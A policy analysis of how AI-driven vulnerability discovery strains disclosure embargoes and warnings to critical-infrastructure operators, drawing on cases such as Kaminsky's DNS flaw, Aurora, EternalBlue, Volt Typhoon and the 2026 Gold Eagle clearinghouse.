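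More people are also looking for vulnerabilities. The Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited in public vulnerability records between January and October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. Most of the credits went to people who had never received one before.

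In October, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, became public earlier than planned. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could expose a site even if its own code was secure. The security companies Wiz and Calif and the AI company OpenAI all reported them. Lbath and colleagues, who describe only one flaw, say that the three reports came within six weeks and that attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. According to The Hacker News, details leaked on October 20, a day before the patches and two days before the planned disclosure.

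Laboratory results have been less dramatic. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave publicly available models the exact files containing six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. But those models were current in May, and an attacker can make many more attempts. *HoF-Bench* (2026) found that repeated scans turned up more known flaws. Dividing the same number of scans among different models turned up even more, because each model missed some flaws that others found.

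That result may help explain why duplicates have become common even though flaws remain plentiful. People who search the same code with similar models will tend to find the same flaws. A flaw that a company finds with an unreleased model should be safer at first, but only until others have a model as good. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models match closed models' scores on security tests about eight months later.

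Officials can't get a monthly rate for the formula from this evidence. Bagnall's figure of one third is a rough count by one project, and it covers people who reported what they found, not criminals. Still, it is strong enough to make RAND's 5.7% a poor guide to flaws that ordinary AI tools can find. RAND's figure might still be reasonable for a weakness that took an unreleased model and months of mathematics to find, although two AI companies separately found weaknesses in encryption within months of each other.

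Software projects are already shortening their embargoes. The Linux team normally holds back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or up to 14 in exceptional cases. It also asks people who publicly report an AI-found flaw to leave out the code that triggers it, so that other developers can help with the repair but attackers don't get a working example. The CVE Program, which assigns identifiers to public vulnerabilities, has written pilot rules under which AI laboratories should check for duplicates and notify suppliers before going public.

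### The 2008 flaw in the internet's address book

The domain name system (DNS) translates a website's name into the numerical address of a computer. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a quick way to plant false addresses in DNS servers, which would let an attacker send a bank's customers to a fake site.

A DNS server accepted a reply only if it carried the right transaction number, one of 65,536 possibilities. Attackers already knew they could send forged replies and hope to guess the number. If they failed, the server stored the real answer, and they might have to wait hours before trying again. Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking for a series of made-up names within the same domain. Each name gave the attacker a fresh set of guesses, and one success could redirect the whole domain.

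Kaminsky told a few specialists, and 16 people met at Microsoft's headquarters at the end of March to plan a repair. Microsoft, Cisco and other makers released their patches together on July 8. The patches made servers send each question from a randomly chosen port, so an attacker had to guess a second number. This protects against many kinds of forgery, so the patches did not reveal exactly what Kaminsky had found. He asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw until he presented it in August.

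They had waited 13 days when, on July 21, Thomas Dullien, who was not part of the group, published a nearly correct guess. The security company Matasano, which knew the details, then accidentally posted a confirmation. Attack code appeared within days. By then many operators had installed the patch, though far from all. Among visitors to Kaminsky's test page, the share with vulnerable servers had fallen from 86% in the first days to 52%.

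The small group had kept its secret for more than three months, as the leak formula would predict for 16 careful people. The secret became much harder to keep once the patches showed every expert where to look. Kaminsky got two weeks instead of the full month he wanted, but they were useful because operators had patches to install.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will need next and starting on it early. Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most of the world's computers, let one program use traces of this work to read another's secrets. A researcher at Google reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on January 9, 2018.

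During the long, seven-month embargo, other researchers found the flaws independently. Linux developers also had to prepare some of the repairs in public, and outsiders noticed the large, oddly urgent changes. The technology site The Register published a report on January 2, and the companies brought their announcement forward to the next day.

US authorities learned of the flaws when everyone else did. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, because it knew of no attacks using the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers early, including Chinese companies. CERT/CC, a non-governmental centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps coordinate disclosures, had no advance notice either. Its first public advice was to replace the processor, which was impractical for almost everyone. It soon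 advised installing updates instead.

In the two-clock example, telling one more organisation raises the chance of a leak by at most 0.1 percentage points. Leaving out the people who would have to advise operators did more harm than that. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that infrastructure operators should take part in coordinated disclosure, along with governments and software makers. Thousands of operators cannot keep a secret, but a few could help test a patch on the equipment they run.

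A company might hesitate to tell a government for another reason, which is that the government may want to use the flaw.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

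On May 12, 2017, attackers used a Windows flaw to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. A patch for the flaw had been available for two months, but many organisations had not installed it.

The NSA's bet against rediscovery was reasonable. At RAND's rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of going unnoticed by others for five years. But the agency failed to keep the secret. The simple formula is misleading here because it treats each leak as a separate accident, when an agency that stores many tools together can lose them all in one theft.

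Using a secret tool can also reveal it to others. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which other researchers had linked to China, was using a version of NSA tools in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published their version. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools from an NSA attack it had observed. Swire's model describes this kind of learning from each attack, and in this case the attacker would have been the NSA.

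### How the US government decides what to keep

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it for spying, police work or military use. The process dates from 2010, and the White House published its current charter in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack.

An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA with a recommendation. Other agencies then have five business days to object. If they cannot agree, a board decides. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Defense. The board can also compromise, for example by telling operators how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. Once a year, it normally reviews each flaw it has kept secret.

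The charter's criteria overlap considerably with the two clocks. Members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would patch it and customers would install the patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. They also consider the harm to American companies and to relations with allies if people learned that the government had kept the flaw secret.

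Dave Aitel, a former NSA employee, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, called the process "ill-equipped" to settle such technical and operational questions. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which quotes them, adds that if flaws last long enough and rediscovery is rare enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose them.

Others think the government keeps too many flaws secret. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That number is weak evidence because it depended on an estimate of how many flaws the NSA holds. Critics have also objected that agreements with foreign governments or private sellers can keep a flaw out of the process, and that outsiders see too little to judge the results. Few figures are public.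 The intelligence agencies reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had previously decided to keep, but they did not report how many it still held.

AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret and makes a yearly review look too slow. If each retained flaw had a 5% chance of being rediscovered each month, other people would find 46% of them between reviews. At RAND's rate, they would find about 6%. It would be better to review the flaws every month or two, or whenever a much better AI model appears. The security company Rapid7 has also called for changes to the process, among other reforms for AI-discovered flaws.

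It is less clear how the process applies to flaws that AI companies find. The charter exempts flaws that researchers report and intend to disclose quickly, which should cover most ordinary software flaws. A weakness in encryption that will stay dangerous for years does not easily fit that exemption. The June 2026 executive order told agencies how to measure AI models' cyber abilities but, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), did not address how flaws found by AI would reach defenders. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse launched in July, does part of that job by working with companies and infrastructure operators to check, disclose and repair such flaws.

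## What do earlier warnings to critical sectors show?

Long before Gold Eagle, US officials had to warn operators about dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. The closest parallel to an AI capability warning is Aurora, a 2007 experiment in which government researchers destroyed a generator by remote command before any attacker had tried it. The warnings about the year 2000 computer problem, the Shields Up campaign of 2022 and the warnings about the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon each partly resemble the AI warnings.

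### Aurora: a danger shown before any attack

A generator that feeds the grid has to turn in step with the grid's alternating current. In the Aurora test, at the Idaho National Laboratory in March 2007, researchers opened the circuit breaker that connected a generator to the grid, which let the generator drift out of step. When they closed the breaker, the grid abruptly forced it back into step. They repeated this until the mechanical stress damaged the generator, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. The attack required control of a breaker rather than a flaw in the generator, so no software patch would remove the danger.

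DHS told very few people about Aurora at first. Tim Roxey, who led the private sector's work on Aurora, testified that DHS approached the nuclear industry in February, before the test. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009), the record of an October 2007 hearing. DHS marked the information "For Official Use Only" rather than classifying it, because private companies would have struggled to act on classified material. In March it briefed some utilities at an invitation-only meeting, according to Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*. But Security Management's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009) reports that DHS barred members of an industry committee from discussing Aurora with the wider membership.

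Most power companies had to wait until June 21, when the electricity industry's information sharing center sent a restricted notice. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, ran the center. The notice listed work to finish within 180 days, such as tightening remote access to the devices that protect equipment, training the staff who use them and sealing unused ports. It also listed longer-term work and emergency steps that companies were to plan but carry out only if someone started using the technique. NERC had no complete contact list, so it relied on five trade associations to pass the notice on.

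That autumn CNN obtained and broadcast a video of the test, in which the generator shakes and smokes. CNN left out some details at the department's request. The public and any potential attacker now knew such an attack was possible, but the companies that had to prevent it still had only the June notice to work from.

### What power companies did about Aurora

Nuclear plants responded fastest. Roxey testified that by September 20 they had completed 100% of the work, including work on nearby grid equipment. He was probably referring to the first stage, since the 180-day deadline was still to come. The industry had only 65 sites, and its technical team held weekly meetings with all of them. Roxey presented this as a success for voluntary cooperation. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, had also asked each of them for progress reports after 60 and 180 days,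 and few owners would ignore such a request.

Officials knew much less about other power companies. At the October hearing, a congressman asked Greg Garcia, the DHS official responsible for cybersecurity, what share of them had acted. Garcia replied that the department did not collect that information and could not compel companies to provide it.

NERC had estimated that about 75% of the transmission grid had protections in place or under way, but based this on phone calls, meetings and a few unsolicited reports. It then sent a written survey to 65 contacts, who passed it on, and received answers covering 133 organisations. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (2008), the answers showed that companies had completed or started 94% of the short- and medium-term measures.

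That figure overstated the response. Companies had completed 60% of the measures and described another 34% as "in progress", a label that could cover almost any amount of work. Of the 64 respondents that needed to train staff, only 28 had finished doing so. The survey had aimed for major organisations, and the number it covered was equal to about 7% of the more than 1,800 grid owners, operators and users that NERC later listed.

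The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, proposed requiring each company to report which equipment it had protected, how, and when. Trade associations worried that the answers would leak, so FERC's staff settled for voluntary interviews with more than 20 utilities, each lasting six to eight hours. Kelliher (2008), then FERC's chairman, told Congress in *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resiliency and Security* that no utility had ignored the notice, but that there was "a broad range of compliance" because each had interpreted the threat and the advice differently. All of them asked for more technical information.

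The interviews are better evidence than the survey, even though the sample was small and did not yet include city-owned utilities. NERC's president, Richard Sergel, agreed that FERC had the best information available. The interviews also suggest a cause. According to *Testimony of Joseph McClelland* (2009), the notice had left companies unsure which measures they needed and which equipment the measures applied to. Engineers can't protect the right breakers without knowing what makes a breaker dangerous. Roxey made a related complaint that the message sometimes changed as it passed from technical experts to policy staff. In October, some people still said Aurora was too difficult to exploit to matter.

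James Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee, doubted that anyone could find "a more disorganized, ineffective response". The law was partly to blame. Kelliher explained that officials could issue a quick notice that companies were free to ignore, or a binding standard that might take years. Standards were also written in public, which would have revealed the weakness before companies had dealt with it. Kelliher wanted the power to impose temporary binding rules when an intelligence or national security agency identified a threat to the grid.

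NERC improved its system by creating three levels of alert. Companies that received either of the top two had to report what they had done, though NERC could not fine them for doing nothing. In October 2010, more than three years after the first notice, it used the system to send a second Aurora alert with much more engineering detail. NERC (2010) required a first report within two months and another every six months until the work was complete.

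### The Aurora documents become public

In May 2014 someone used the public records site MuckRock to ask DHS for documents about Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign unrelated to the generator test. On July 3 the department mistakenly sent more than 800 pages about the test instead, according to SecurityWeek. Dale Peterson, who founded the industrial security company Digital Bond, noted that many of the pages were from old weekly reports.

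DHS said that it had checked the papers for sensitive material before releasing them, but Control Global's *Aurora and DHS* (2014) argued that several pages gave attackers a "specific hit list" of American infrastructure and explained how to attack it. By then power companies had been able to consult a restricted technical library on Aurora for several years, so those that had used it had a long head start on any attacker who learned the details from the release.

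It is unclear how many did. Eight weeks after the release, Control Global's *Aurora mitigation status and lack of industry credible response* (2014) claimed that the industry had done little beyond paper studies, partly because many utilities thought the test unrealistic. Its account differs from NERC's 94% because the survey mostly counted steps such as better control of remote access, while Control Global was looking for hardware that protects equipment even if an intruder gets control of the breaker. Two utilities were testing such devices with the Defense Department, and the devices had not disconnected anything by mistake.

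### The year 2000 problem: a warning with a date

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. A bank might miscalculate interest, or a controller might shut down a machine because its maintenance seemed a century overdue. Governments did not have to choose whom to tell, because almost every organisation used computers and secrecy would not have protected anyone. Clinton (1998) warned in *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* that the fault could disrupt or shut down systems that run critical infrastructure.

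Operators could test for the Y2K bug themselves. A power company could set the clock on a spare controller to December 31, 1999 and watch what happened at midnight. It also knew the exact deadline for repairs. But it often didn't know whether its suppliers, its customers and the companies it shared a network with would be ready.

Many companies were reluctant to tell one another whether their equipment was ready for the year 2000. If a supplier said its equipment was ready and it then failed, customers might use the statement against the supplier in court. The U.S. Congress found in the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) that this fear was holding back information that others needed to make repairs.

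The act gave general protection to "year 2000 statements", including a rule that courts would not treat one as changing a contract or warranty. A company could get stronger protection by labelling a written statement a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". Opponents in a lawsuit then generally could not use the disclosure against the company to prove that what it said was true. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000*, a company could also pass on someone else's statement if it made clear that it had not checked it.

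FindLaw's *Time Sensitive Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act Requirements* explains that the protection did not cover fraud or bad faith, and that a customer might still use a disclosure that revealed a coming breach of contract. Companies could get protection for some statements they had made before the act. But the act did not require disclosure, so a company that had done no work could stay silent.

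January 1, 2000 brought only scattered, mostly minor computer failures, and people have argued ever since about what that proved. Sceptics concluded that consultants and officials had exaggerated the danger, because some countries and many small firms had prepared far less than large American companies and had no more trouble. Engineers who had done the repairs replied that they had found real faults in testing and fixed them. They added that countries that started late often relied less on computers, or used software that its makers had already repaired for everyone.

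Engineers found real faults, but that doesn't show that every dollar was well spent. The calm isn't evidence for either side, because either successful repairs or an exaggerated threat would have produced it. A better test would have compared similar organisations that did and did not make repairs, but few operators would leave a power station unrepaired for the sake of a comparison. It would have been more practical to publish the faults engineers found in testing and what each would have done if left unfixed.

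### Shields Up: an alert without an end

CISA launched Shields Up in early 2022, as Russia prepared to invade Ukraine. The campaign urged all American organisations to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, particularly from Russia. Officials had good reason to warn everyone, since they could not say which American organisations Russia would attack, if any.

The advice was mostly what a careful organisation should have been doing already. Peterson (2022) listed measures such as patching, testing backups, requiring a second proof of identity for remote access and writing an incident plan. He found only two that suited a period of heightened danger, stepping up monitoring and lowering the threshold for reporting events. Peterson thought it was a mistake to tie permanent good practice to a temporary threat. A manager who agreed to test backups because of the war might reasonably stop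 when the war dropped out of the news.

The name "Shields Up" implied that the alert would eventually end, but CISA gave no date or condition for ending it. When Peterson asked CISA's director, Jen Easterly, when it would end, she suggested that the country might move to "Shields Normal" instead. Easterly and Inglis, the national cyber director, wrote in *Shields Up*, a 2022 opinion article, that the heightened state had become "the new normal". GovCIO Media's *Increased Cyber Defenses are the New Normal, Top Cyber Officials Say* reported that the campaign was "here to stay".

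CISA does not appear to have formally announced an end to Shields Up. It later ran a related campaign called Shields Ready, which the law firm Steptoe mentions alongside Shields Up. The original alert therefore became standing advice, much as the colour-coded terrorism alerts had stayed at raised levels for years.

It is hard to know what the campaign achieved. One official told GovCIO Media that the message had "resonated" with the American people, but that does not show that they improved their security. CISA did not require organisations to report what they had done, so it had no data comparable even to NERC's weak survey. The absence of a major Russian attack on American infrastructure in those months is little evidence that the campaign worked, because Russia may never have intended one.

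### Volt Typhoon: private calls and public advisories

Officials warning about Volt Typhoon already had victims to help. According to The Record's *US is still chasing down pieces of Chinese hacking operation*, the United States and its allies revealed in May 2023 that the group had targeted American telecoms networks, transport hubs and military facilities on Guam, after Microsoft analysts discovered the activity. China denies involvement.

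The hackers used legitimate tools already on their victims' computers, a method called "living off the land". An antivirus program has little to detect when an intruder uses the same commands as an administrator, so defenders have to notice odd behaviour, such as an engineer's account logging in at an unusual hour. This requires detailed records and someone with the time to study them.

By February 2024, US agencies had found the group mainly in communications, energy, transport and water organisations, according to CISA, NSA and FBI's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. Some victims were small organisations with limited security. The agencies published guidance on detecting the group so that operators nobody had contacted could search their own networks.

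Officials also worked with victims privately. Easterly (2024) told Congress on January 31 that CISA was helping "several" infrastructure operators in more than one sector deal with intrusions. That day the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted the group's use of hundreds of poorly secured home routers to reach its targets. A week later, in a joint release published by TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, Easterly said the intrusions that CISA's teams had found and removed in several sectors were "likely the tip of the iceberg".

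A private notification can be much more useful than an advisory, because the operator learns that it has an intruder to remove. But officials first have to find the victim. CISA's *Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats* describes how they did so in one Chinese hacking campaign. Evidence from government networks and tips from companies helped investigators get copies of servers that the hackers had rented. The copies revealed more of the campaign, and officials could then contact known or suspected victims, though they would not have contacted an operator that left no trace on those servers.

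The US government has never published a total number of Volt Typhoon victims. Brandon Wales, then CISA's executive director, said at a conference that any figure would probably be too low, according to The Record. At the same event, his colleague Eric Goldstein said the hackers had entered some places that had no reasonable espionage value, which suggests they were preparing to disrupt services. Easterly later said that officials did not know the full extent of the intrusions, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

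In the latest account, The Record reported that researchers at the industrial security company Dragos had found Volt Typhoon still active, and another group breaking into utilities and then handing over its access. It also quoted an expert who expected part of the country's infrastructure to remain compromised because some companies would never reach the point of looking for intruders. The report gives no better number than earlier accounts, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the victims officials found, or how many of the victims they told had removed the hackers.

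There is a case for keeping the details secret, since a list of known victims would show the hackers which intrusions nobody had noticed. A rough count for each sector would reveal much less, and could help a water utility's manager persuade a town council that the danger was not confined to large companies.

### Which lessons apply to warnings about AI

| Warning | Could an operator check whether the danger applied to it? | Was there a date? | Public evidence of what operators did |
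|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Yes, if it knew which equipment mattered | Only for the repairs | A survey and interviews, with different results |
| Year 2000 | Yes, by changing a clock | Yes | Voluntary statements, then the day itself |
| Shields Up | Only by reviewing its general security | No | Very little |
| Volt Typhoon | Only with good records, or a call from officials | No | Scattered official remarks |
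| AI hacking ability | Partly, since it can test its network but not an unreleased model | No | Little so far |
| Weak encryption, December 2026 | Partly, since it can list its encryption but not see which is weak | Only for the replacement | Little so far |

Aurora is most useful as a lesson in how much detail to give. The encryption warning of December 2026 repeated the main fault of the 2007 notice by asking operators to set priorities without explaining exactly what was weak. FERC's interviews suggest that conscientious operators will act, but in different ways, and that many will ask for more information. After the 2007 notice, the power industry went through years of confusion before it got its technical library. Officials had better reasons for secrecy this time, but they could prepare for operators' questions now by letting a few engineers at equipment makers and large operators see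 the restricted details.

Officials should also copy the reporting rules that NERC adopted after Aurora, but ask more specific questions than its first survey did. It is much harder to give a vague answer to "Have you listed the devices whose encryption you cannot update, and how many are there?" than to "Is the work in progress?"

Replacing encryption is a lot like preparing for the year 2000. In both cases an organisation has to search old equipment for a hidden component, depends on its suppliers, and may have to replace devices that it can't update. With encryption, though, nobody knows when an attacker will be able to exploit the weakness. A government deadline such as 2030 can help a company plan, but the danger may arrive earlier, and there is no set date on which the company will find out whether its work succeeded.

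A law like the 1998 act could also help with AI. After a private warning from officials, a company's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible about its weaknesses. Legal protection for honest statements about readiness would give the company more reason to tell customers how prepared it was. However, a list of flaws that an AI model found in a hospital's network would be far more useful to a criminal than a statement about year 2000 repairs was. Companies would have to share the general state of their preparations openly but disclose the flaws only to people who could help fix them.

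Private notification is harder to adapt to warnings about AI capabilities, because there are no victims to call. Officials can sometimes look for exposed equipment instead, as they could with the Siemens controllers in August 2026, but that doesn't work when the warning is about a general improvement in AI's hacking ability.

Officials also cannot expect to lift a warning about AI. A warning prompted by the war in Ukraine could be lifted if Russia withdrew, but a model that can break into networks will not lose that ability, and others will soon match it. It would be more honest to give each warning a review date and to say then what has changed, so that operators know whether the latest message contains anything new.

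The biggest difference between AI and the earlier threats is how fast AI changes. The physics of generators did not change in the 40 months between the first Aurora notice and the second, so the late advice was still correct. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about 360-fold growth over 40 months. The trend may not last that long, but if officials take three years to clarify a warning about AI, attackers will have long since stopped using the models it describes.

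## How does a warning reach operators, and who is missed?

A warning can also be delayed in reaching the people who need it, especially if it has to pass through trade associations, as the first Aurora notice did. US officials now have several other routes, from secret briefings to public web pages, and in 2026 the White House added a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. Most of these routes work well for a large bank, but they may all miss a small water utility.

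### Classified briefings

Officials can tell operators the most in a classified briefing, where they can describe the intruders and explain how the government knows about them. But they can brief only people with a security clearance, which can take months to get, and usually only in a secure room. Even operators on the section 9 list, whose staff have priority for clearances, had trouble getting classified information.

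The briefing may also not reach the person who has to do the work. A cleared executive can't repeat the secret parts to the engineer who maintains the pumps, so officials often write an unclassified version that keeps the advice and leaves out the source. That version takes time, and if it leaves out too much, the engineer won't know which equipment to fix first.

### Information sharing centers

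An information sharing center collects warnings from agencies and from its own members, who all belong to one sector. When a member is attacked, the center's staff can remove its name and send the details to the other members within hours. A hospital can then learn how intruders got into another hospital without learning which one. But an operator gets these warnings only if it joins, usually for a fee, and they help only if someone there reads them.

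The centers label messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which limits how far a recipient may pass them on:

- RED is only for the people who receive the message directly, for example at a meeting.
- AMBER+STRICT allows sharing with those inside the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- AMBER also allows sharing with the organisation's clients.
- GREEN allows sharing within the wider community, but not in public.
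- CLEAR sets no limit.

The labels have no legal force of their own. Recipients mostly respect them because a careless member may not get the next message.

A poorly chosen sharing label can keep a warning from the people who could act on it. A contractor that receives an AMBER message may pass it to the utilities it serves, because they are its clients, but a utility needs permission to send one to its contractor. If only the contractor understands the controllers, the utility can't use the warning until it gets that permission. The agencies avoided this problem in their August advisory on Siemens controllers by letting anyone share it.

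No information-sharing center yet specialises in AI. The White House ordered one in 2025. But in February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

### Alerts that require a reply

The power sector has the most formal system, with three levels of alert that NERC created after Aurora. The lowest, an advisory, only gives information. The second recommends specific steps. The highest describes steps NERC considers essential and needs approval from NERC's board. Companies must reply to alerts at the top two levels.

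These alerts go to the companies on NERC's registry, so NERC knows whom to contact. The registry covers owners, operators and users of the main grid, but many small utilities that only distribute power locally are not on it. NERC also normally notifies its overseer, FERC, at least five business days before issuing an alert, though it can move faster in an emergency. Five days is a long time when attackers can use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. The system is therefore better suited to long projects, such as replacing old encryption, than to flaws that operators must patch the same day.

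Water utilities have no comparable system, so officials who warn them usually don't learn who has read the message.

### Public advisories and direct notices

A public advisory can reach the most operators, but it helps only those that notice it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA had been sending fewer alerts and that NIST now provides context for only some newly published flaws. He blamed both changes on reduced staff and money. A utility with no analysts of its own may need that context to tell a dangerous flaw from a minor one.

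Officials can also contact an operator directly if they can identify it. An internet search may reveal a water pump's controller and its IP address, but the address often belongs to the telephone company that supplies the plant's connection. The company knows its customer's name, but privacy law generally prevents it from simply giving that name to the government.

In the defense authorization act for 2021, Congress gave CISA the power to issue a subpoena ordering the provider to identify the customer. Each subpoena can cover up to 20 devices. They must be of a kind used in critical infrastructure, such as industrial controllers, and not home computers or phones. Once CISA identifies the owner, it has seven days to tell them about the vulnerability.

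Subpoenaing providers to identify owners works for a few dozen exposed controllers but would be slow for thousands. Finding the owners of 2,000 devices would take at least 100 subpoenas, and CISA would have to wait for the providers to answer before it could call any owners.

| Route | Who receives it | Usual delay | Who misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | Cleared staff, mostly at large operators | Short for people with clearances, months for others | Operators with nobody cleared |
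| Information sharing center | Members | Hours to days | Operators that have not joined |
| Power sector alert | Companies on NERC's registry | Five business days or more, unless urgent | Many small local utilities |
| Public advisory | Anyone who looks for it | Time for agencies to agree on the text | Operators with nobody to read it |
| Direct notice | The owner of a particular device or network | Time to identify the owner | Operators whose exposure officials have not seen |

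### What the June order offered small operators

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was unusual in singling out small operators. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make it easier for operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" to get security tools, which could include the most capable AI models where appropriate.

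The order deals with tools rather than warnings, but the tools can help warnings reach operators. A utility that signs up for a free tool gives the agency a current contact, and its staff have a reason to open the agency's next email.

The order also lets a few organisations learn about a new model early. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the voluntary scheme can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners", partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A trusted partner doesn't need a separate capability warning, because it can see for itself what the model can do.

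The order sets no criteria for choosing these partners, so officials and developers could pick the firms that run software for small banks, or the large banks again. It also does not ensure that anyone else will hear what the government has learned. The tests of the models' hacking abilities are classified, and the sentence that allows agencies to share the results "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate" does not mention operators.

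A rural hospital that gets no help has little recourse, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court and the work under it depends on available funds. The order directs the White House budget office to look for suitable grants for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, but a hospital short of staff is more likely to need someone to install the patches.

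### How Gold Eagle is meant to work

The order also required the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The administration announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle.

Gold Eagle receives reports mainly through VINCE, an online system the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can report a flaw there, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Software then checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it, and ranks it by importance. The most important reports go to CERT/CC, the university's disclosure center, which can work with the product's maker on a patch. Gold Eagle is also supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, so that several teams with expensive AI models don't all examine the same program while nobody looks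 at another.

In the last step, Gold Eagle is meant to give agencies and companies what the White House (2026) calls "prioritized and actionable" information about threats and repairs. The launch statement does not explain how this information would get from the clearinghouse to a particular power company or clinic. Gold Eagle also can't make anyone install a patch.

The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA said in an August fact sheet that it was helping to run Gold Eagle.

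Outsiders know little about what Gold Eagle has done. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws from several sectors, but did not say how many had been received or repaired. It also did not name the participating companies, though Anthropic has said it would take part.

### What experts doubt about Gold Eagle

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards on handling vulnerabilities, thinks such a clearinghouse could help by checking AI-generated reports and removing duplicates before they reach the volunteers who maintain open-source software. But she told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have the money for enough analysts, and that reports might wait weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute said automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports. That should speed up sorting,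 but someone still has to find the right developer and agree on a repair.

Moussouris also called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". The 2016 theft of the NSA's tools shows how much damage such a loss can do. At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the data. CISA has also made mistakes of its own, and Luta Security recounts that keys to the agency's Amazon cloud services sat in a public code repository for six months.

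Other critics see no need for the project. Alex Stamos of Corridor pointed out that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning about vulnerabilities, and wanted the government to restaff the agency instead. The industry has also set up its own schemes: Akrites (the Linux Foundation), Athena (Chainguard) and Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat). Choosing the Treasury to lead made some sense after large banks became early users of Mythos. But Moussouris said the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships with researchers that CERT/CC and CISA had built up over decades.

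It is also unclear how many companies will contribute. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, named industry participation as one of the biggest challenges.

The most serious doubt for operators is whether finding and ranking flaws was ever the main problem. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that every security team he had worked with already had more repairs than it could complete. CISA keeps a list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used, and even federal agencies miss its mandatory deadlines. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that Andersen's answer, at a conference in August, was "ruthless prioritization". Good ranking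 would help a utility that has received forty patches and can install two this month, but not a utility that can't install any.

Gold Eagle could do the most good in the last step. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, doubts that most people will report flaws to Gold Eagle first, but he thinks telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it is "a really important role for the government". Unlike a volunteer programmer, the government knows which industries foreign hackers are studying. It could use that knowledge to tell a gas company which patch to install first, or how to protect a controller that it can't patch.

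### CISA's reduced capacity

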